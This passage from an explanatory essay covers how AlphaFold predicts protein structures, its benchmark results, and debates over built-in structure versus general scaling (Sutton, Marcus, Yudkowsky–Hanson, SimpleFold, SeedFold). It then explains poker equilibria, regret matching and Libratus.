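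The main part of the network works on two tables. One holds the lined-up sequences. The other, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions, so the table for a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two positions relate, and a simple calculation on the finished entry estimates the distance between them.

Both tables pass through 48 blocks of the same design, which DeepMind calls Evoformer blocks. For each pair of positions, a block multiplies the sequence table's entries for the two positions within each sequence, then adds up the products over all the sequences. Positions that change together affect this sum, which the block uses to update the pair table. The pair table then influences which positions the network compares when it next processes the sequences.

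The distances also have to fit together. If A is within 8 Å of B, and B is within 8 Å of C, then A and C can be at most 16 Å apart, so a table that puts them 30 Å apart describes an impossible structure. The Evoformer's triangle updates address this by revising the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. DeepMind's researchers fixed which entries influence which, but the network learned how during training.

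Next, the structure module uses the tables to build a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and shifts and rotates each one freely over several rounds. Although the real chain is continuous, the pieces can separate during these rounds, which allows the network to correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. At the end, a short calculation with conventional physics formulas repairs broken links and similar faults but does not make the overall shape more accurate.

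The network then feeds its results back in as inputs and repeats the process, for four passes in all, a procedure DeepMind calls recycling. Jumper and colleagues read out a provisional structure after every block of every pass, 192 in total. The structures mostly improved in small, steady steps. The prediction for one protein reached its final shape within the first few blocks, while the prediction for a coronavirus protein called ORF8 changed shape several times and needed nearly all of them. This is a kind of search for a good shape, but AlphaFold repeatedly revises one structure instead of comparing many alternatives as Stockfish does.

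AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. A score above 90 means the prediction is very likely to agree closely with experiment, and a score above 70 means the backbone is probably right. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.76. They are much more useful than KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning during a cyclic attack.

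### The data AlphaFold 2 learned from

AlphaFold's main training data came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they measure. DeepMind used structures released up to April 2018. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold built on decades of this experimental work.

During training, the researchers also hid or altered some letters in the aligned sequences and had the network restore them. This taught it which positions vary together, without the researchers specifying a formula for the correlation.

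The network also learned from its own predictions. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, with three quarters of its examples from this set and the rest from the PDB. This improved accuracy considerably.

The procedure resembled self-play, but it had no rules to determine whether a result was correct. The only check on a prediction was the network's own confidence in it, so the method probably worked only because training on measured structures had already made the first network accurate.

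### Better than which humans?

AlphaFold 2's backbone predictions in CASP14 had a median error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. CASP also ranks groups by their total score over all the proteins. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second-placed Baker group 92.1. AlphaFold 2 remained accurate outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative in the training data. These were whole chains, in which a small error in the angle between two parts can put many atoms out of place.

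Calling AlphaFold 2 superhuman takes some interpretation, because people can't look at a sequence of 300 amino acids and draw the protein's structure. The human baseline in CASP is a team of specialists using whatever software they choose, which is a tougher standard than in chess, where the human plays without an engine. AlphaFold 2 beat all these teams by a wide margin.

For much of CASP's history, entries with human input did better than servers, which are programs that return predictions automatically, but that advantage has gone. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 125 expert groups and 36 servers predicted the structures of single proteins in CASP16, held in 2024. The highest-scoring individual entry was a server that uses AlphaFold.

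Predictions are scored by how closely they match the experimental result, so no prediction can score higher than the experiment. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most predictions for single proteins now agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. In a few cases the prediction may be more accurate than the experiment, since one CASP16 assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three measured structures.

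AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of single proteins more accurately than any team of experts, and often about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. It is also much faster, as the network needs about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids.

### AlphaFold 3 and the latest results

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) introduced a version that predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Researchers call this co-folding. AlphaFold 3 keeps the pair table and the triangle updates but relies less on related sequences. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement, much as image generators turn random dots into a picture.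 Because the diffusion model places individual atoms of any molecule, AlphaFold 3 could train on nearly everything in the PDB.

On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of small molecules within 2 Å of their measured position, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. The best previous program reached 38%, according to Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. Given the binding site in advance, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a widely used physics-based program.

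CASP15, in 2022, had brought a large improvement for complexes of several proteins, as research groups adapted AlphaFold 2 to them. Progress then slowed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found AlphaFold 3 only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 in CASP16, and the results varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task in CASP16 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | No wrong folds, and most predictions near the limit of experimental accuracy |
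| Protein complexes | About 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between the parts, probably below experimental accuracy |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores for three of eight targets |
| Position of small molecules | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3, but an average of nearly 2 Å because of some large failures |
| Strength with which small molecules bind | Rank correlation of 0.42 with experiment |
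| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several shapes | Accurate structures of a previously unknown shape for one of ten targets |

With a rank correlation of 0.42, the predictions identify the stronger binder of two molecules about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups did no better when they had the measured structures. For complexes without antibodies, the best group's average on another quality score rose only from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.59 in 2024, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

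CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) refers to a "performance plateau" and lists categories chosen to focus on weak areas. At the results conference in Rome in late 2026, a joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and antibody complexes. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the candidates. They give rankings but no accuracy figures, so their report doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

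Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun off, announced a system called IsoDDE in February 2026. The company says the system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on one hard benchmark. Scientific American reported that outside scientists were impressed but had to guess how IsoDDE works, because the company has not disclosed its methods.

Public projects are also adding data and models. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released an open co-folding model and 717 new structures of proteins bound to small molecules, as Colbert (2026) describes in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) covers a new open atlas of structures predicted by the program ESMFold2.

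### Has AlphaFold learned physics?

A program could reach this accuracy by learning something like the forces between atoms, or by learning which shapes tend to go with which sequences. The two are hard to tell apart on natural proteins. Their predictions should differ on proteins or molecules unlike anything in the training data, where the forces still apply but the familiar patterns may not.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function, a way of scoring how well a shape suits a sequence. They gave the network a protein's sequence and candidate shapes, but no related sequences, and used its output to rank the candidates by quality. They propose that related sequences lead the network to roughly the right shape, which the energy function then refines. If so, AlphaFold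 2 is a little like a chess program, which also has an evaluation function and a way of narrowing down what to evaluate.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 adds little. This makes sense if the sequences only help the model find the right region. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents also do much worse at folding proteins without databases. Yuan and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 and 3 can accurately predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins with no related sequences.

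Other evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned physics is ambiguous. In one CASP14 protein, it arranged the amino acids correctly around a zinc atom that was not part of its input. But the PDB contains many zinc-binding sites, so it could have done this by memorizing such sites, without learning the chemistry.

Masters and colleagues tested how AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs respond to chemically absurd changes to proteins. They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. All four programs put ATP in roughly the right place, and AlphaFold 3 was within 0.2 Å. The researchers then changed every amino acid in the binding site to glycine, the smallest one, which removed most of what had held the ATP there. The programs still put it in the same site in much the same way. When the researchers instead filled the site with eleven bulky phenylalanines, which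 should have left no room, two of the programs still put the ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms.

CDK2 was in the programs' training data, so the researchers repeated the experiment on an enzyme that was not, and got similar results from three of the four programs. They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, the small molecule stayed in place after they disrupted the binding site, whichever change they made. The program's confidence scores were of little use in identifying these errors.

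The test is somewhat unfair, because these programs have to put the molecule somewhere, and the PDB has few examples of molecules failing to bind. Still, they could have put it outside the binding site. When Masters and colleagues added one small chemical group to a sugar, a program called Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its site at once, and AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually as the researchers added more groups. The overlapping atoms are a clearer error, since real atoms cannot overlap.

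Memorisation seems to explain much of the success with small molecules. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four leading programs on 2,600 structures released after the programs' training data ended, and concluded that they "largely memorize ligand poses" (a ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein). *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* tested fats and related molecules, and found that AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed these molecules correctly more often than older programs did, even in unseen complexes. When predictions also had to be physically possible, most of the AI methods did worse than AutoDock Vina.

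Small molecules are a different problem from folding, and there are fewer structures to learn from, so these results don't directly contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov. But some of the failures do involve folding. CASP16 included a shortened bird virus protein. In the experiment, the end of the shortened chain folded back to form a flat sheet with the beginning. Most predictions showed the end as a long helix, probably because it has that shape in the full protein. Yuan and colleagues attribute the error to the programs' insensitivity to missing pieces.

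Proteins that switch between folds cause similar trouble. Human lymphotactin, for instance, alternates between two quite different structures. An accurate energy function should have a minimum for each, but AlphaFold was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. Masters and colleagues cite research that attributes its predictions of switched folds to memorised structures. In at least one counterexample, from CASP15, several groups correctly predicted a previously unseen rearrangement caused by a single mutation.

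AlphaFold 2 most plausibly learned an energy function that works well for natural proteins but unreliably for proteins unlike them. The PDB contains proteins that laboratories managed to measure, and most of these have a stable shape. A network can therefore do well on it by learning which shape best suits a sequence, without learning whether the sequence would hold a stable shape at all. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones may be a similar weakness.

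### A physically bounded task

AlphaFold can predict structures well without complete physics partly because its task is physically bounded, meaning that the same laws and the same twenty amino acids apply in every case. A protein from a newly discovered microbe is a new arrangement of these familiar parts. The laws don't change when someone makes a prediction, and there is no opponent looking for weaknesses in the program, as there can be in Go. Predicting the structure of a single protein is also a closed task, with a string of letters as input, a set of atom positions as output, and distance from the measured structure as the measure of success.

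The training examples, unlike chess games, have to come from laboratories, and there are few of them for RNA. RNA obeys the same physical laws as proteins and has only four main building blocks, yet in CASP16 the best deep learning methods predicted its structure no better than traditional ones did. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is the shortage of training data. In 2024, the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures.

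## Hand-built structure or general-purpose scaling

If scarce data explain the weak predictions for RNA, how much did AlphaFold's design matter for proteins? Every system described so far combines structure that people built in with skill that came from data or computation, and researchers disagree about which contributed more.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known case for data and computation is the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge.

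Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. During a single research project, the available computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and programs built around human knowledge often use it poorly. To Sutton, only search and learning seem to scale without limit.

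Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

Stockfish fits this pattern well because its developers replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a neural network. AlphaGo Zero also fits, since it became stronger than AlphaGo without training on human games. Deep Blue is a poorer example because it contained a great deal of hand-built chess knowledge, though Sutton credits its victory to massive search.

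Sutton also concedes more than he seems to intend in his example from computer vision. He writes that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, which draws on the very useful human knowledge that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner.

### Marcus on AlphaZero's built-in structure

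A year before Sutton's essay, Marcus (2018) objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* to DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. He treats the cognition of any person or machine as a function of its experience and of the algorithms, forms of representation and knowledge it starts with. A blank slate would start with no knowledge, no particular representations and only a minimal learning rule.

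DeepMind's programmers built tree search, the rules of Go, the layout of the board and convolutional layers into AlphaGo Zero. They also had it use the rotations and reflections of Go positions. They dropped this for AlphaZero because chess lacks those symmetries, a decision that required knowledge of both games.

Marcus compared these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the screen pixels, the score and a list of joystick actions. It was not given the rules and did not use tree search. He reasoned that this system could not have mastered Go unaltered, so some of AlphaGo's strength must have come from the extra structure. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and never published the failure, but he offered no evidence for this.

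DeepMind later ran something close to the missing experiment. MuZero, which searches without the rules, matched AlphaZero at the board games, so the rules were less important to the search than Marcus's list implies. But MuZero kept tree search, which Marcus had considered the most important item on his list.

Sutton and Marcus agree about what AlphaZero contains, although Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure and Sutton counts it as one of the two great general methods. Their substantive disagreement is about other tasks. Marcus expected each kind of problem to need its own built-in parts, such as operations on grammatical trees for language, geometry for three-dimensional scenes, and some understanding of other people's minds for forming coalitions. Sutton holds that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that designers should build in only methods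 that can discover those contents.

The fluency of general language models counts against Marcus's view of language, since nobody built grammar into them. His narrower warning holds up better. He noted that if a small set of parts is enough for one category of task, it may well be enough for similar tasks, but nobody can assume it will work for very different ones. He limited his conclusion from AlphaZero to two-player games with no chance and no hidden information.

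### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also reopened an older dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued over whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they nicknamed "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge about each domain and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better architecture could matter much more than either.

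Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet it played better than the version that used human games. One laboratory built it with a simple design, without a market full of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

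He also conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if Hanson's view were right, even narrow systems should need a lot of specialised knowledge, and AlphaGo did not.

Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than anyone can. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one that general AI would need. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected any system as broad as the world economy to be complicated too. The best evidence would be how complex strong, broad systems are, and the human brain was arguably the only example. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that big, sudden innovations that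 greatly improve a system's performance could also change his mind, in particular an important difference in architecture between the brains of humans and of other primates.

Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero alone provides little evidence about general AI, because Go comes with a perfect simulator and an exact score. It does provide some evidence about the value of accumulated knowledge, as Yudkowsky argued, since the program did better without the centuries of knowledge people had built up about Go. Its simplicity is partly misleading, though. The four Google TPU chips Yudkowsky mentions are only the hardware it needed to play a game, and training took far more.

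By Hanson's own test, general language models are now evidence against his view, because they are broad and their basic design is fairly uniform. But they only partly support Yudkowsky's, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned Go without it.

### What AlphaFold 2's parts contributed

Protein structure prediction is a harder test for Sutton's view because AlphaFold 2 has many more specialised components than AlphaZero. Its designers built in a table of related sequences, a table of residue pairs, triangle updates and a structure module.

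In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a system, retrain the system without it, and measure how much accuracy falls. When Jumper and colleagues did this to AlphaFold 2, most single removals had a limited effect. Accuracy fell little without the measured structures of similar proteins. It fell more when they replaced the triangle updates and some related features with a simpler kind of attention, the operation that lets each element of a transformer's input draw information from the others.

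Removing both invariant point attention and recycling reduced accuracy more than any other change in the study, though removing either one alone reduced it only modestly. Invariant point attention is the operation in the structure module that compares positions in space. It gives the same result however the whole protein is turned, so the network never has to learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein. Recycling runs the network repeatedly on its own results. Presumably these repeated passes can correct mistakes that a cruder structure module makes, and a good structure module leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

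Ablations of this kind can therefore understate a part's importance when another part of the system can substitute for it, or overstate it when only that design needs the part.

DeepMind itself later removed invariant point attention. According to *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), AlphaFold 3 replaces it with a general-purpose transformer. AlphaFold 3's designers no longer built in the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its structure, so the network had to learn this from examples. They kept the pair table and the triangle updates.

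### SimpleFold

Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) went much further in *SimpleFold*, building a folding program almost entirely from ordinary transformer blocks of the kind that image generators use. It takes no related sequences as input and has no pair table or triangle updates. The team randomly rotated each protein every time it appeared in training, so that the network would learn for itself that orientation is irrelevant.

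SimpleFold starts with a protein's atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place. In training, the network receives a mixture of each atom's true position and a random one, and learns to predict how fast and in which direction the atom should move. Suppose an atom's true coordinate is 10 and its random starting value is 2. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The correct speed is 10 − 2 = 8, which covers the remaining 6 units in the remaining three quarters of the time. To predict a new structure, the program usually takes 500 small steps, and the network predicts new speeds at each one.

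The network still has some knowledge of chemistry built in. It receives a standard three-dimensional shape for each kind of amino acid and groups atoms by the amino acid they belong to. Part of the training also scores the distances between nearby atoms directly. This is very little compared with the knowledge built into AlphaFold 2.

The team trained six versions, with about 100 million to about 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and tested them on 70 proteins from CASP14 and 183 from CAMEO, a service that continually evaluates prediction programs. The table shows average GDT scores out of 100 and the median error over the CASP14 proteins. RoseTTAFold2 uses related sequences, as AlphaFold 2 does. ESMFold and OmegaFold instead use a protein language model, a network trained on protein sequences much as a general language model is trained on text.

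| Program | Related sequences as input | CAMEO score | CASP14 score | CASP14 error (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | 84.4 | 78.3 | 3.0 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Yes | 84.5 | 74.0 | 3.3 |
| ESMFold | No | 82.6 | 62.2 | 4.0 |
| OmegaFold | No | 76.7 | 62.5 | 4.0 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | No | 74.6 | 51.3 | 9.0 |
| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion | No | 79.9 | 63.0 | 4.7 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | No | 80.2 | 63.9 | 3.9 |

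AlphaFold 2's error is larger here than in its official CASP14 result, which leaves out the worst-fitting part of each protein. The Apple team also ran it without the measured structures of similar proteins.

The largest SimpleFold model reaches 95% of AlphaFold 2's score on the CAMEO proteins, which is remarkable for a program with so little specialised design. On the harder CASP14 proteins it reaches 82%. Wang and colleagues call SimpleFold competitive with the best programs, which is fair for CAMEO but generous for CASP14. Its average on CASP14 is higher than ESMFold's, though its median is slightly lower.

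SimpleFold did better on proteins with no known related sequences. On 62 proteins designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary history, SimpleFold averaged 87.7 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.0. On 77 natural proteins without known relatives, AlphaFold 2 was slightly ahead on the same score, while SimpleFold was slightly ahead on a measure of local accuracy. Much of AlphaFold 2's lead on ordinary proteins therefore probably comes from the extra information in its input, and less from its architecture.

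Despite its simple design, the largest version takes 37 seconds with 500 steps to predict the structure of a protein of 256 amino acids, while AlphaFold 2 takes 8. At 1,024 amino acids, both take about 111 seconds. Using 200 steps cuts the largest version's time at that length to 45 seconds, and AlphaFold 2 also has to search its sequence databases first.

### Where SimpleFold's knowledge came from

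Wang and colleagues conclude that folding programs may not need complicated, specialised architectures. Their own program does not need one, but specialised programs contributed a great deal to it.

Only about 160,000 of the structures SimpleFold trained on had been measured in laboratories. The rest, nearly 9 million for the largest version, were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. AlphaFold 2 made its predictions using related sequences, a pair table and triangle updates, so SimpleFold learned from a model that has the components it leaves out. Similarly, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network plays without search but learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, which does search.

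The Apple team tested this objection. They trained a version with 700 million parameters only on measured structures, used it to predict structures for other sequences, and trained a new version on those predictions. Then they repeated the process.

| Training structures for the 700-million version | CAMEO score | CASP14 score |
|---|---|---|
| Measured structures only | 72.6 | 50.1 |
| Measured, plus its own predictions (one round) | 74.1 | 55.6 |
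| Measured, plus its own predictions (two rounds) | 74.9 | 56.5 |
| Measured, plus predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold | 78.8 | 59.1 |

SimpleFold scored about 4 points higher on CAMEO and 3 points higher on CASP14 when trained on the older programs' predictions instead of its own. Its performance therefore doesn't collapse without those predictions, and the strong form of the objection is wrong. But the experiment doesn't completely remove the older programs' influence, because the team reused the same sequences, many of which it had originally selected because AlphaFold 2's predictions for them had high confidence scores.

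The experiment also left the protein language model in place. SimpleFold relies on a description of the amino acid sequence from ESM2, a language model with 3 billion parameters that Meta trained on protein sequences and that stays fixed while SimpleFold trains. ESM2 learned which amino acids tend to appear together across huge numbers of proteins, which is much of what AlphaFold 2 gets from its table of related sequences. SimpleFold therefore still gets this information through ESM2. SimpleFold and ESMFold, which also depends on ESM2, fail in similar ways on some of the same proteins. They get the local shapes right but put them together wrongly, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to ESM2.

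None of this refutes Sutton, who recommends learning from as much data as possible and would presumably accept data from any source. ESM2 is a good example of a general method, because it learned about proteins from raw sequences. But SimpleFold does not show what a general-purpose design could have achieved if nobody had built AlphaFold 2. The nearest evidence is the version trained only on measured structures, which scored 28 points below AlphaFold 2 on CASP14.

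*Proteína* (Geffner, Didi and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA program that generates new protein shapes. It too gets top results with a transformer that has no built-in rotational symmetry and only optional triangle layers. But it also relies on AlphaFold 2, which predicted all of the structures it was trained on, up to 21 million of them.

### SeedFold's wider pair table

Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance tried scaling up the specialised design instead. They started with a network like AlphaFold 3 and tested which part to enlarge. They widened each entry in the pair table from the standard 128 numbers to 256 and then 512, and in separate experiments they doubled the number of layers in the main network or in the part that places the atoms.

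Widening the pair table helped most, with the largest gain from 128 to 256 and a smaller one from 256 to 512. Extra layers did little, probably because recycling already makes the network very deep in effect. The team concluded that the pair table had been too narrow to hold all the information the network needed about how two positions relate.

The computation for triangle updates grows with the cube of the protein's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. The team therefore also built a version with another kind of triangle attention, for which doubling the length multiplies the computation by only about four.

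SeedFold beat AlphaFold 3 on most of the protein tasks in the FoldBench benchmark. It correctly placed antibodies on their targets in 53.2% of cases, against 47.9% for AlphaFold 3, but its lead on single proteins was very small. It did worse with DNA, at 72.6% against 79.2%. The gains come from more than the wider table, because the team also trained on 26.5 million structures, about 147 times as many as laboratories had measured. Nearly all were AlphaFold 2 predictions, although measured structures made up half of the examples drawn in training.

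The team's reason for wanting so much data bears on the argument between Sutton and Marcus. A general-purpose transformer that has to learn about rotation for itself may do badly with few examples, so they trained theirs on millions of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which has rotation built in. When they removed these predictions partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell immediately. Built-in structure and data can thus partly substitute for each other, and here the data came from an older program with built-in structure.

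The two studies don't compare SimpleFold and SeedFold on the same benchmark, so they don't settle which approach is better. SeedFold does show that developing the specialised parts further still improves results. Sutton would predict that this advantage will fade as computing power grows. He may be right, but the number of measured structures grows much more slowly than computing power.

### A general design can still give a narrow system

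SimpleFold's transformer blocks are the same kind used in image generators and are closely related to those in general language models, but it can only predict protein structures. Marcus correctly argued that game-specific features lock AlphaZero into one game. But SimpleFold has far fewer domain-specific features and is almost as limited, so hand-built structure can't fully explain narrowness.

Most of the rest of these systems' narrowness comes from their training. SimpleFold was trained only on proteins, and only to place their atoms more accurately. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was trained only on chess positions and plays only chess. The choice of inputs and outputs also matters, because a network that can output only the coordinates of atoms could not answer a question about chess even if it had learned the game.

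The "general methods" Sutton praises are general in that they work on many problems, one at a time. His essay gives no reason to expect that using such a method on one problem will produce a system that can solve others. The largest SimpleFold model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the extra size made it better at predicting protein structures without giving it any other ability.

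## Poker without a model of the opponent

Poker players cannot see one another's cards, so they can bluff by betting on a weak hand in the hope that everyone else will fold. People who play for money study each other's habits and watch for signs of nerves. Because skill at poker seems to depend on understanding people, the game looks more likely than chess to need general cognition.

Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that a poker program must infer its opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles. A player can infer a hand without knowing how that particular opponent plays. For example, a large bet suggests a strong hand because sensible players bet that way. The programs that beat professionals inferred hands in roughly this way and did almost nothing to adapt to anyone's style.

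Most of the research concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two players, and "no-limit" means a player can bet everything they have. Before the betting starts, one player must put in a fixed sum called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the hand and any money already bet), match the opponent's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

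### Strategies that cannot lose on average

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees that a player who alternates seats won't lose in the long run, however the opponent plays. Suppose Anna plays such a strategy against Ben, and at equilibrium the first seat wins an average of v per hand. Ben can't gain by changing his strategy, and his gains are her losses, so she averages at least v in that seat whatever he does. By the same argument, she averages at least −v in the second seat. If they swap seats after every hand, her long-run average is therefore at least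 zero.

An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, but not guaranteed to win. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock still breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random. Poker allows many mistakes that do worse than break even, such as folding a very strong hand, so an opponent who makes them loses money to an equilibrium strategy even if the strategy does not detect them.

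### Regret matching in rock-paper-scissors

Regret matching is a method for finding an equilibrium through repeated play. After each round, a player works out how much better or worse every move would have done than the one they made, and adds the differences to running totals called regrets. In the next round, they choose each move with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero.

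A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Anna starts with no regrets, so she picks her first move at random. The table lists regrets and probabilities in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna's result | Her total regrets | Her next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
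| 4 | Rock | Scissors | +1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |

In round 1, paper would have tied, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. In round 4 Anna won, so the other moves would have done worse and their totals fell.

Her probabilities happened to match the equilibrium after round 3, then moved away. Only her average probabilities over all the rounds settle down. If both players use the method, their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Neither could then have done noticeably better by always playing any one move against the other's mix of moves, so their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

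Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends this to games with many decisions. It keeps separate regrets for every situation a player can face, defined in poker by the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The program plays a hand against itself, then goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it controls both sides and can compute how each would have responded. It starts with random play, and in a two-player zero-sum game its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

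### How bluffing follows from the mathematics

A much smaller game than Texas hold'em shows why an equilibrium strategy includes bluffing. Anna has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Ben has a middling hand. The pot is $100. If Anna doesn't bet, they show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If she bets $100, Ben can fold or pay $100 to see her cards. She should always bet with the unbeatable hand, so her only decision is how often to bet with the worthless one.

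| Anna bluffs with | Her average if Ben always folds | Her average if Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| No worthless hands | $50 | $100 |
| Half of them | $75 | $75 |
| All of them | $100 | $50 |

For example, if Anna bluffs with half of her worthless hands and Ben always calls, her unbeatable hands win $200 each and her worthless ones lose an average of $50, so she averages $75 a hand. She makes the same average whatever Ben does, but if she bluffs at any other rate, he can hold her below it.

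One in three of her bets is then a bluff. Calling costs Ben $100 and wins him $200 if she is bluffing, so on average he breaks even. In general, for a pot P and a bet B, bluffs should make up B / (P + 2B) of the bets. If she bet $300 into the same pot, 43% of her bets should be bluffs.

Regret matching pushes both players towards these rates. When Ben folds too often, Anna's regret for not bluffing grows. Once she bluffs more, Ben's regret for folding grows. The calculation needs the sizes of the pot and the bet, but no information about how brave Ben is or what Anna's expression shows.

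### Libratus

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is far too big for this method to handle directly, since the standard research version has about 10^161 decision points. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University describe how their program Libratus got around this.

Libratus first solved a simplified game. In the last betting round, it sorted about 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups and treated every hand in a group alike. It also considered only certain bet sizes, since a bet of $101 is much like a bet of $100. It used no human games, but Brown and Sandholm chose most of the bet sizes based on what earlier poker programs had done. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the computation for Libratus at over 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 years on one processor core.

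The result was a "blueprint" strategy, detailed for the early betting rounds and crude for the later ones. When play reached the third round, Libratus calculated a finer strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping cards. If the opponent then bet an amount not included in this strategy, Libratus recalculated.

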